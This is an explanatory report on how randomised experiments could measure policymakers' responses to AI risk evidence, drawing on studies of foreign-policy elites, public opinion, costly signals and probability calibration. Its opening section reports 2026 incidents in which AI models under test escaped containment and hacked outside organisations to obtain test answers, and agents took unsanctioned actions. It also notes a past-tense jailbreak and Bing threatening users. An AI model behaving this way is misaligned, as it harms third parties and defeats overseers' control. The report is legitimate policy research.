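# Controlled experiments on how policymakers judge evidence about AI risk

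## What these experiments are and why AI raises the question

An elite experiment is a randomised experiment whose participants hold, or have held, positions of political, administrative, military or corporate power. The researcher randomly gives some participants one piece of information and others a different piece, then compares what the two groups judge or do. Political scientists have often used the method to study foreign policy, with members of parliament, ambassadors and military representatives as participants. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021) write in *Elite Experiments* that for decades many in the field thought such work too risky, costly or difficult. All three have run such experiments, and they think the difficulty is overrated.

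Governments now have to make decisions about AI based on test results, incident reports and forecasts. Ordinary observation is a poor way to find out whether this evidence changes policymakers' minds.

### The warning of September 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that its own models had hacked three outside organisations. Its staff found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents running on an OpenAI model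 had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. Members of Congress cite this event in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026).

Five state legislators responded on 3 September in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". They asked the leading AI companies to agree immediately on a common pace of development that outside parties could verify, and to keep to it until safety research had overtaken the race to build stronger systems.

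The five lawmakers had already written the laws named in the statement's title, so the statement may not show that the hacking of a company changed their minds. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2026) lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 of 2026. Wiener had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, so he already thought AI needed rules before the hack.

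The sponsors did ask for something new. Their laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and an agreed pace of development goes well beyond that. So perhaps the incidents did move them. But a good deal else happened in the same weeks:

- On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, as described by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
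- OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company labels "critical", at about the time of the statement.
- Wiener was running for Congress, having come through the June primary that Washington Examiner's *California 11th district primary results* (2026) covered. By June, political committees with an interest in AI had already spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, Fortune (2026) reported.

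Any of these could explain the new demand, alone or together. Public statements may also overrepresent legislators who were moved by the reports, since those who read them and were unmoved had no reason to issue a statement.

The same puzzle arises in Washington on a larger scale. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed government testing of the strongest models. Afterwards he cited the incident as "precisely why" such testing was necessary, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). On 10 August twenty-nine House Democrats demanded an explanation from OpenAI. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) notes that three days earlier President Trump had complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". Senator Bernie Sanders later told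 CNN that his colleagues were "beginning to wake up", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). He may be right, but checking would require comparing the Senate with an otherwise identical one that had never heard of the incidents.

### What random assignment adds

The lack of a second Senate to compare against is an example of a general problem. For any participant, let $Y(1)$ be the answer they would give after seeing the evidence and $Y(0)$ the answer they would give at the same moment without it. An answer of 1 means they support a rule, and 0 means they don't. The effect of the evidence on that person is $Y(1)-Y(0)$. Nobody can observe both terms, because each person either has seen the evidence or has not.

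What an observer can do is compare people who saw the evidence ($T=1$) with people who did not ($T=0$). The difference between their average answers breaks into two parts:

$$E[Y \mid T=1]-E[Y \mid T=0] = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid T=1] + \big(E[Y(0)\mid T=1]-E[Y(0)\mid T=0]\big)$$

The first part is the effect of the evidence on those who saw it. The second, in the large brackets, is the gap that would have existed between the two groups even without the evidence. That gap is probably wide for politicians who seek out AI incident reports and speak about them.

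Random assignment makes the bracketed term zero on average. If a coin toss decides who sees the evidence, a person's group doesn't depend on party, past bills, constituency or election prospects. Outside events don't bias the comparison either, because if a company releases a new model halfway through the study, both groups hear the news. That leaves the treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome caused by receiving one version of the information instead of another. Researchers call the version of interest the treatment and the version they compare it with the control. A plain survey of officials' views on AI has no such comparison, so it records opinions without showing what produced them.

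Suppose 200 state legislators take part in an experiment. A random half read one paragraph about AI agents breaking into a company during a test. The other half read a paragraph of the same length about a routine software upgrade. Everyone then says whether they would back a rule requiring independent audits of the most powerful models. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second say yes, the treatment effect is 15 percentage points.

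That number is a net figure, so the paragraph might have won over 20 legislators in every hundred and put off 5. A duller or more alarming control paragraph would have given a different number. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to about 29. The whole effect comes from people whose answer was still open, since a committed sponsor like Wiener would say yes in either group.

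### Three designs

Most experiments on elites put the treatment in a vignette, a short description of a situation with some details varied at random, and ask participants to judge it or make a decision. Dietrich and colleagues point out that an official asked directly about a sensitive current matter may simply give the politically correct answer, whereas an invented case lets the researcher learn about closed-door reasoning without raising that matter. Vignettes need careful wording because they are informative only if the varied detail changes the belief it is meant to change and no other, a condition called information equivalence.

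A conjoint experiment is a vignette design that varies many features at once. For example, an invented incident report might come from the company itself, a government institute or a newspaper, the harm might or might not have reached outsiders, and the failure might have happened once or repeatedly, which makes 12 versions. Each participant sees several pairs of reports and says which report in each pair more urgently calls for a hearing. Because the researcher picks each feature at random and independently, the effect of a report coming from a government institute rather than a company is the difference in how often participants pick each kind, averaged over the other features. The design also collects more data when participants are scarce. If 100 officials judge five pairs each, they produce verdicts on 1,000 reports, although one person's answers resemble each other and so give less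 information than answers from 1,000 people.

In a field experiment, the researcher sends a real briefing or message to randomly selected offices and records what they do, such as which members sponsor a bill or ask for a meeting. This avoids relying on what people say in surveys, which may differ from what they do. The researcher has less control, though, because an office may not open the briefing, or an aide may forward it to an office in the control group.

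### Who decides

Dietrich and colleagues adopt a strict definition of elites from earlier work: core decision-makers who occupy top positions, rank highest in their branch of authority and exercise significant influence over social and political change. This definition includes senators but excludes the aides who read incident reports and draft bills, which is a problem for a study of how evidence reaches decision-makers. "Officials" is a more useful term here, meaning anyone who makes or directly prepares public decisions. This report treats the leaders of AI companies as a separate group, because the two groups make such different decisions that a question written for one will often make no sense to the other.

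Legislators sponsor bills, vote, hold hearings and demand information. The bills of July and the letters of August 2026 are typical.

Regulators work within existing laws, and much of their discretion is over how much to require. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate possible systemic risks. How much evaluation effort the law can justify requiring is still unsettled, according to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). US agencies must consider public comments before they issue a final rule, and much of their evidence comes from those comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related dockets, the public files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information.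 Among comments of equal length, those from businesses supplied less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

It is harder to see how regulators then use the material. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. The study's author thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. A citation to a comment in a final rule is therefore poor evidence that the comment changed anyone's mind.

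Leaders of AI companies decide whether to train, test, release or pause models, and they can act far faster than governments. Anthropic, for example, began its review of test transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. These leaders also hold much of the evidence the other two groups want, and they choose how much of it to publish, within the limits of disclosure law. An experiment on them would have to test both how they respond to a worrying result and whether they pass it on.

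### What counts as AI risk evidence

Evidence about AI risk consists of test results, incident reports, demonstrations, forecasts and expert statements about what AI systems can do or what harm they may cause. Officials received all five kinds in 2026.

- A test result: OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.
- An incident report: Hugging Face's own account of the break-in, published on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's. Officials may meet such reports at second hand. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), carries an AI-generated summary.
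- A demonstration: researchers have shown that putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report this in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.
- A forecast: the same volume contains four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which the OECD developed and which run from stagnation to acceleration.
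- An expert statement: the July appeal by company employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the signers.

Officials can watch a demonstration happen, but they have to take a forecast on trust, and some scholars reject forecasts of AI catastrophe outright because no past data exist to calibrate them. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence base uneven because it is solid for harms such as AI-generated media and cyberattacks, but consists of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. Researchers can test which kind of evidence officials find convincing by varying the evidence while keeping the underlying claim the same.

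### How much proof before rules

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. Officials who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. More testing would not fully solve the problem because developers keep much of what they know private, major legislation takes years while the best systems improve from month to month, and a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its behaviour afterwards.

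Some answers try to avoid the choice. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) defends "adaptive governance", in which institutions act on the best evidence available, state what they are unsure of and revise their controls as more evidence comes in. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, favours "radical optionality", which holds that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal powers they might need (LawAI, 2026).

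The sharper dispute is over the burden of proof. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said California's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress who opposed the bill said there was little scientific evidence of the mass-casualty harms it addressed, and feared it would unintentionally harm American competitiveness. Seventeen researchers wrote the same year that highly committal policies should require strong evidence of the risks behind them. The case for this view is strongest for rules that are costly and hard to undo.

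Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect these statements to argue against them. They first argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies disclose selectively; for example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen, and the industry pays for much of the research. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

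Casper and colleagues also distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, an ingredient ban is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because registration, outside risk assessments and compulsory incident reports are how a government gets evidence.

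The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The seventeen researchers reserved their high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, and they also called for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues mainly object that the seventeen gave regulators no particular role in these measures. That objection gained some force in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic's three intrusions came to light only after staff reviewed old test runs, which no federal rule required them to do.

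Both camps also assume that officials respond to evidence. Those who want a high standard of proof assume that officials will act once the evidence meets it; otherwise their policy amounts to waiting indefinitely. Casper and colleagues, answering the objection that process rules are a slippery slope to stricter ones, predict that if stricter rules follow, it will be because the new information persuaded policymakers. If only the already convinced read the reports, or if each party reads only its own, process rules will mostly produce paperwork. Adaptive governance has the same weakness, since it needs institutions that actually revise their policies.

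Tran and colleagues cite research which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both political sides. This pattern has at least two possible explanations. The two sides may receive different papers, or they may receive the same papers and use only those that suit their views. Citation counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an experimenter can, by giving the same paper to members of both parties and a control text to others.

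The dispute over how much proof to require can be tested in a similar way. A researcher could randomly give officials strong evidence of a risk, weak evidence or none, and then ask whether they support one substantive rule and one process rule. If support for the substantive rule rises with the strength of the evidence, officials respond as advocates of a high standard expect. If weak evidence is enough to raise support for the process rule, they reason as Casper and colleagues would like. If support for neither rule changes, the strength of the evidence makes little difference to the people the dispute was meant to guide.

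## Vignette experiments with foreign policy leaders and officials

### From students to officials

Researchers running experiments about war and diplomacy used to recruit mostly students and members of the public because they are easy to reach. That works for questions about the public, such as whether information about international law changes what ordinary people think of solitary confinement. But officials and other elites make most of the critical decisions about international law, as Hafner-Burton points out in *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law*. People who have never negotiated anything will still answer questions about an imagined treaty negotiation, but their answers may bear little relation to what a negotiator would do.

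In 2013 Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor reviewed research on how elites make decisions. According to Hafner-Burton's later summary, experienced decision-makers tend to use different rules of thumb from other people. They are often less averse to losses and readier to cooperate, they value future outcomes more, and they behave as if they will meet the same opponents again. They are also prone to overconfidence. A researcher who has tested only students can't simply adjust the results to predict how leaders would behave, because patience might make a leader more careful in a crisis while overconfidence might make the same leader less careful.

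The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, has surveyed foreign policy leaders on and off since 1975, according to *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026). These surveys mostly recorded opinions. In 2006, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz ran an experiment with military officers to test whether findings from students carry over to the real world. In 2022, Kertzer and Renshon described the rise of experiments and surveys on elites as one of the major developments in political science of the previous decade, but they thought the number of studies had grown faster than agreement on what makes a good one.

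### Status and losing causes

Some questions can be studied without real leaders. To identify them, Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, suggests asking whether leaders differ from easily recruited people on an attribute that should affect the outcome. He studied status, meaning standing in a hierarchy, which scholars have long linked to war. Theories of status and war nearly always also involve power, and students have little of it.

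Renshon recruited political and military leaders attending the Senior Executive Fellows programme at Harvard's Kennedy School, and a demographically similar control group from the Boston area. He primed some participants to fear a loss of status, meaning that he brought this fear to mind before the main task. Participants then played the "Island Game", framed as a story of war and peace, in which they chose repeatedly between putting more money into a losing cause and walking away. The money was real, whereas earlier research on this problem had relied almost entirely on imaginary investments. Money already spent is gone whatever the player does next, so continuing to pay because of it is a mistake, known as the sunk cost bias.

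Participants who feared losing status wasted more money on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Renshon then separated participants by power. Under the threat of losing status, powerful participants showed no significant decline in judgement, while those with less power wasted considerably more of their money. The results were similar whether he measured power as actual authority or as a person's own sense of having it.

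This second finding is weaker than it looks, because Renshon assigned the threat at random but could not assign power. Powerful people may also be richer, more experienced or better trained, any of which might explain the result. Power also doesn't seem to protect people from sunk costs in general. In experiments in Belgium, Canada and Israel, incumbent politicians escalated their commitment more than non-politicians did. Both results could be true, since Renshon measured the response to a threat, while the other experiments compared politicians with non-politicians without one.

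For AI, the closest parallel is a company executive who has spent heavily on a new model and then sees a worrying test result. Stopping would waste the money, and the company might lose its place among the leaders. A researcher could tell a random half of a group of managers that a competitor is about to overtake them, and then see whether they spend more of a real budget on a failing project than the other half do. However, an executive who presses on with a dangerous model might make a lot of money while other people bear the harm, whereas a player of the Island Game who escalates hurts only himself. The executive's persistence might therefore not be a mistake about sunk costs.

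### Pressure from voters

Unlike Renshon's participants, who played for themselves, legislators also have to think about voters. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested whether public opinion changes what members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, would do in a crisis. In the summer of 2015 they invited all 120 sitting members and 168 former ones to take a 15-minute survey, and 87 of the 288 (30%) answered. About three-quarters of those who answered had left parliament, and 43% had been a minister or deputy minister. The paper's supplementary information gives the full procedure.

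Each participant read a scenario in which ten armed terrorists come out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border, planning to take hostages from a Jewish town. Soldiers catch some of them, but the others escape back into Lebanon. The government is debating whether to attack the terrorists' bases there with planes and special forces, and the security establishment is divided. Half the participants then read that the public strongly supported an attack, that more than 75% of voters wanted one, and that citizens were demonstrating for it and writing to their representatives. The other half read the same text, but with the public opposed to an attack. Finally, participants said whether they would support the attack, on a four-point scale from strong support to strong opposition.

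The parliamentarians were more willing to use force when the public supported it. When asked later in the survey what would happen if a government defied strong public feeling about a war, for example whether it would fall or lose seats, they expected serious political damage.

With 87 people in two roughly equal groups, the 95% confidence interval around a difference in yes-or-no answers can be about 21 percentage points either way, so only a large effect would stand out clearly from chance. Members of left-wing parties made up 40% of the sample but 26% of everyone eligible, while members of religious parties made up 4% of the sample but 17% of everyone eligible. That doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups, but the average effect for the whole parliament could be different if religious legislators respond to public opinion differently from left-wing ones.

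Tomz and colleagues gave everyone the same arguments for and against the attack and the same split among security experts. This helps to preserve information equivalence, since legislators might otherwise have taken public support as a sign of a worse threat. Every version mentioned public opinion, so the experiment measures the difference between a supportive and a hostile public but can't show whether support encouraged legislators or opposition deterred them. The vignettes also presented polls, demonstrations and letters together, so their separate effects are unknown.

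Tomz and colleagues also studied a second way voters might affect policy, by choosing leaders who already agree with them. In a conjoint experiment, they asked citizens in Israel and the United States to compare invented parties or candidates. In the Israeli version, each party had randomly chosen positions on economic, security and religious policy, along with details about its size and leader, which allowed 23,808 different parties. Each participant judged four pairs. Before giving an opinion, participants had to say which features the two parties shared and which differed, as a manipulation check to test whether they had noticed and understood what the researchers varied. In both countries security policy affected people's choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a leader's gender, race or experience.

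Public opinion seems to affect officials even on nuclear weapons. *Atomic Responsiveness*, a 2025 article, surveyed sitting members of the British Parliament and government employees in policy roles in Britain and the United States. The survey varied how much of the public supported a nuclear strike in a realistic scenario. Strong public support made participants noticeably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It also changed how willing they thought their national leaders were to order a strike. The effect was weaker for retaliation after a nuclear attack.

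Pressure from constituents is probably the easiest feature to adapt to AI. A researcher could replace the tunnel with a report of AI agents breaking into a company, and vary whether voters want an immediate pause in development or want the government to stay out. Disagreement among AI researchers could replace the split among security experts. The conjoint design could test whether voters give a candidate's position on AI as much weight as a position on the economy. Voters in Israel and the United States gave security policy that much weight, but this doesn't show that they would do the same for AI.

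### What officials think voters want

Legislators in the Tomz experiment read a clear statement of what the public thought, but in ordinary politics they have to work it out for themselves. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues studied how well foreign policy leaders do this, using seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024 that covered 4,852 leaders and 13,687 American adults. The leaders included congressional staff, executive branch officials, academics, journalists, think tank experts and heads of interest groups. They estimated what share of Americans held a given view, such as that the United States should send weapons to Ukraine, and the researchers compared these estimates with the public's survey answers.

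The elites' guesses were close to actual support on only one of 24 questions, which was about using force to protect oil supplies. Across the questions, the correlation between their average guess and actual support was 0.06, so the guesses were almost no help in telling popular policies from unpopular ones. In earlier studies of domestic issues, the same correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97.

On average, 80% of elites underestimated public support for internationalist policies, and 93% overestimated support for isolationist ones. In 2018 and 2020, for example, at least 95% of elites underestimated how many Americans thought trade was good for the economy.

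Kertzer and colleagues considered two explanations: that elites stereotype the American public as inward-looking, and that they project their own views onto it. The results fit the stereotype explanation better. If elites were projecting, those who support a policy should overestimate its popularity and those who oppose it should underestimate it, which is the usual finding on domestic issues. But even elites who supported an internationalist policy underestimated its popularity, and even those who opposed an isolationist one overestimated it.

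To test the stereotype more directly, the researchers added an experiment to the 2018 surveys, which had 588 elite participants and 1,000 members of the public. All participants read about an African country that has invaded a weaker neighbour and is killing civilians, which also raises worries about terrorism and migration. A random half read that NATO supported military action to drive out the invaders, and the rest read that NATO opposed it. Participants gave their own view on sending American forces, then estimated what percentage of the public would support it.

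NATO's endorsement raised actual public support by 19 percentage points but raised elites' estimates of that support by only 4. Elites underestimated the mission's popularity by 28 points when NATO opposed it and by 43 points when NATO backed it. Members of the public also guessed too low, but their estimates were about 15 points closer in each version. The difficulty of the task doesn't explain why foreign policy professionals did worse than the public.

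Elites who saw the public as isolationist on two other questions made larger errors in the experiment. The gap between people one standard deviation above and below the average on this measure was 8 points when NATO opposed the mission and 13 when it approved. This is a correlation, since the researchers couldn't assign stereotypes at random. Only some participants were officials, but experience in government made no consistent difference. The 588 participants were only about 9% of the 6,335 people in the first mailing, and there is no complete list of the American foreign policy establishment to check whether they were typical of it.

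Misreadings like these can affect policy. Kertzer and colleagues cite Dauber's 2001 argument that the Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia in 1993 because officials assumed the public would turn against the mission. Polls at the time showed Americans were far more willing to stay than the White House thought.

An experiment on AI should therefore ask legislators what they think their voters want before telling them anything. A legislator who already believes that 70% of voters want strict rules learns nothing from a poll showing 70%, and a researcher could mistake the lack of a reaction for indifference to voters. One group could then receive a real poll and another nothing, which would show whether correcting legislators' mistaken beliefs about voters changes their support for a bill.

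We can infer little about the direction of the error on AI from its direction on foreign policy. The foreign policy error seems to come from an old story about Americans and the outside world, and there is no comparably old story about AI. Lobbying may matter more on AI. Scholars often blame it for politicians' misreadings of voters on domestic issues, but it can't easily explain the foreign policy errors, because companies tend to favour the outward-looking policies that elites think voters reject. AI industry money is already flowing into elections, so legislators might well mistake the industry's preferences for their voters'.

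### Ambiguous signals and reputations

Officials also have to judge whether a foreign rival means what it says. A bluffer can say the same things as a sincere rival, so theorists of crisis bargaining tell observers to look for costly signals, which are acts that a bluffer would be unwilling to copy. A leader who makes a public threat ties his own hands, since backing down would hurt him politically. A leader who moves troops to a border sinks a cost, because he has spent the money whether or not he fights.

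In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested whether real decision-makers read signals this way. They ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset and compared the members' answers with the public's. Both kinds of signal changed how determined legislators and the public thought the other side was. But legislators differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences, while their military or political experience did not. The experiment did not assign outlook, just as Renshon's study did not assign power, so it shows that outlook was associated with reading signals differently but can't show that it was the cause.

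Observers also use what they know about the sender. In a conjoint experiment published in 2021, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo found that ordinary citizens judge a country's resolve largely by its military capabilities, stake in the dispute, signals and past actions. The citizens also thought democracies less resolved than autocracies, which contradicts a well-known theory that democracies make more credible threats. A group of elite decision-makers also thought democracies less resolved, and they interpreted costly signals much as the citizens did.

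The three followed this in 2023 with survey experiments on Knesset members and on six national samples in four democracies. Democracies had a considerably better reputation for how they behave in war than in the crises before it. So observers expect different things from a country at different stages of a conflict.

AI companies send signals of both kinds. A company ties its hands when it publicly promises to stop training if a model reaches some danger threshold, and it sinks a cost when it shuts down a valuable project now. Anthropic's halt to its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 was a signal of the second kind. An official could take it as evidence that the company was careful, or that the problem was worse than the company had admitted. A vignette could describe the same incident followed by a promise, a costly halt or nothing, and ask both how dangerous the system seems and how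 far the company can be trusted. Those two judgements might move in opposite directions, which a single question about "concern" would not detect.

The Knesset results also suggest measuring each participant's general attitude to technology companies and regulation before the vignette, since an official's outlook may matter more than years spent on a technology committee. Measuring reputation probably also takes more than one question, because a company might be known for excellent engineering but poor candour, much as democracies do better in war than in crises.

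The theory of costly signals deals with a sender who knows his own intentions and may want to hide them. But a company that publishes an alarming test result may be as unsure as everyone else about what it means. The theory can help explain how officials interpret the decision to publish, but it offers little guidance on how they should interpret the result.

### Agreements with rivals

The state legislators who called for a common pace of AI development in September 2026 were asking competitors to make an agreement and keep it. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) studied which decision-makers like such agreements, using trade as their example. According to Hafner-Burton's essay, they spent almost two years recruiting more than 100 high-ranking Americans from politics and business, among them members of Congress,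 senior staff, top trade negotiators and company executives. They recruited through personal contacts and then through the contacts' peers, and used college students as a comparison group.

One task measured strategic reasoning. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction $M$ of the average. Suppose $M$ is two-thirds. A player who gives no thought to the others might pick 50. A player who expects the rest to pick 50 should choose 33, and one who expects everyone to have worked that out should choose 22. After $k$ rounds of this reasoning the choice is

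$$x_k = 50 \cdot M^{k}$$

With enough rounds of reasoning the number approaches 0, but 0 is a bad choice if the other players stopped after one round. To do well, a player has to guess how far the others will think. A much smaller share of the elites than of the students chose without any strategy, and hardly anyone went beyond two rounds.

To measure patience, the researchers offered twenty choices between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty. A person's patience score was the number of times they chose to wait. Elites were more patient on average, though both groups varied widely. Part of the gap could reflect wealth, since a senior executive may not care much when $100 arrives.

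Participants then made two decisions about an invented trade agreement. They chose how many countries to invite to the negotiations, knowing that a larger group would cover more of world trade but make agreement harder to reach. They also said whether the United States should ratify the agreement, with and without a formal procedure for settling disputes. The researchers described a situation where a country gains most from joining if the others also join and comply, but nobody knows in advance whether they will.

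The elites invited more countries than the students did and were more willing to join. A dispute procedure generally increased their willingness, but how strategically a person reasoned mattered more. Hafner-Burton concludes that people in the same position who face the same problem can make different decisions about a treaty. That seems right, but the researchers did not assign participants to be patient or strategic, so people who reason several steps ahead may also differ in other ways, such as what they have learned about trade.

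An agreement to slow AI development has a similar structure. No company wants to slow down alone, but each might accept a slower pace if it expected the others to keep to it. A pact among a few leading companies would be easier to negotiate than one that also covered their foreign rivals, but it would leave more developers unconstrained. A researcher could present this trade-off to company leaders and officials and randomly vary whether outside inspectors would check compliance. It would be just as important to ask each of them what they expect the others to do, because they may refuse out of distrust of rivals rather than because of the evidence about risk.

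A country that breaks trade rules this year can face retaliation next year, which is partly why patient negotiators find cooperation worthwhile. But if a company that cheated on an AI agreement could gain a permanent lead, there might be no later chance to punish it. Patience therefore might not make people as cooperative on AI agreements as it seems to in trade.

### Harms without precedents

War vignettes can be short because participants already know a great deal about war. An official who reads that troops are massing on a border can fill in the rest from history. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues wrote their scenario to avoid reminding participants of any recent intervention, but still considered in their appendix whether people might have been thinking of Libya.

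Some AI harms have precedents of this kind. Officials have dealt with cyberattacks for decades, and since July 2026 they have had real cases of AI agents breaking into other organisations. But no official has experienced an AI system escaping human control and causing mass casualties. Participants who read about such an event will have to imagine most of it, perhaps drawing on films, the last incident in the news or their general opinion of technology companies. Two participants can then read the same paragraph and judge quite different events. This will make their answers vary more, and any effect will be harder to detect in a small sample and harder to interpret if it does appear.

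Precedents also let researchers check their results. Hafner-Burton recommends combining experiments with observational data and historical case studies, because a survey can't reproduce the setting in which elites decide. If legislators follow public opinion in an invented crisis, researchers can check archives to see whether governments did so in real ones. There are no archives for an AI disaster that has never happened. The closest substitute is the record of how officials responded to smaller warnings, and there have been few such warnings so far.

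Nuclear weapons lie somewhere between the two. No country has used them in war since 1945, yet officials can draw on decades of doctrine and planning when they answer questions about them, while the public often has much less to draw on. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the public's low knowledge and attention help to explain why its views on nuclear use differ from those of national security elites. Many officials may be nearly as new to AI as their voters are, and could be as easily swayed by a vivid story or a popular demand. A researcher could test this by telling a random half of participants about a comparable past event, such as one of the break-ins of July 2026, before everyone reads about a harm that has never occurred. If public opinion or a change of wording moved the other half much more, that would suggest that precedents give officials a firmer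 basis for their judgments.

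## How well officials judge probabilities

Kertzer and colleagues could use a survey to show that foreign policy leaders misread public opinion. Most of the beliefs behind a policy are harder to check, especially probabilities, and much of the evidence on AI risk is stated as probabilities. A forecaster may put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 3%, or an evaluator may write that a new model is "unlikely" to help anyone build a weapon. If officials judge probabilities badly in general, their responses to such evidence in an experiment will reflect that weakness as well as their views on AI.

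### Scoring a probability

A general who gives a plan a 70% chance of success and then loses may have judged badly or had bad luck. Researchers need many estimates to tell which. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true. About 70% of the statements that a well-calibrated person rates as 70% likely are true.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each statement, take the probability $p$ that the person gave, subtract the outcome $o$ (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), and square the result. The person's score is the average over all $N$ statements:

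$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. An estimate of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages about 0.33.

Suppose a person rates ten statements at 90%. If nine are true, the average score is 0.09. If only six are true, it is 0.33, and the person would have done better by answering 50% every time. More generally, if the statements a person rates at $p$ are true with frequency $q$, the expected score is

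$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The first term is the cost of poor calibration. The second is uncertainty that remains even when $p$ is exactly right.

Good calibration alone doesn't make an estimate useful. Someone who knows that half the statements in a quiz are true can answer 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones are true. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a critique of how researchers test AI forecasters, makes a similar point about questions with low prior probability, where repeating the base rate can give better calibration than an honest attempt to predict. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, the ability to give true statements higher probabilities than false ones.

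### Overconfidence among 1,894 officials

In the largest public test of officials' calibration, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Dartmouth political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. About three-quarters were serving military officers, many at or near the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies.

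The colleges ran the surveys as part of their courses, in nineteen sessions between 2015 and 2023, and the officials received personal feedback in return. More than 90% took part in most sessions, compared with 30% in the Knesset survey on public opinion and the use of force. The results probably describe these classes well, but cabinet members may judge probabilities differently from a class of colonels.

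Each survey asked participants to estimate the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, so Friedman could score them as soon as the session ended. Few participants knew the answers for certain, so they still had to judge probabilities, much as officials did in 2002 when they assessed whether Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. A smaller number of statements were forecasts with a fixed date, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and Friedman scored these later.

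Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, according to Friedman's results (the article's introduction gives 58%). By the formula above, estimates like these score about 0.35 on average, which is worse than always answering 50%. Even when officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

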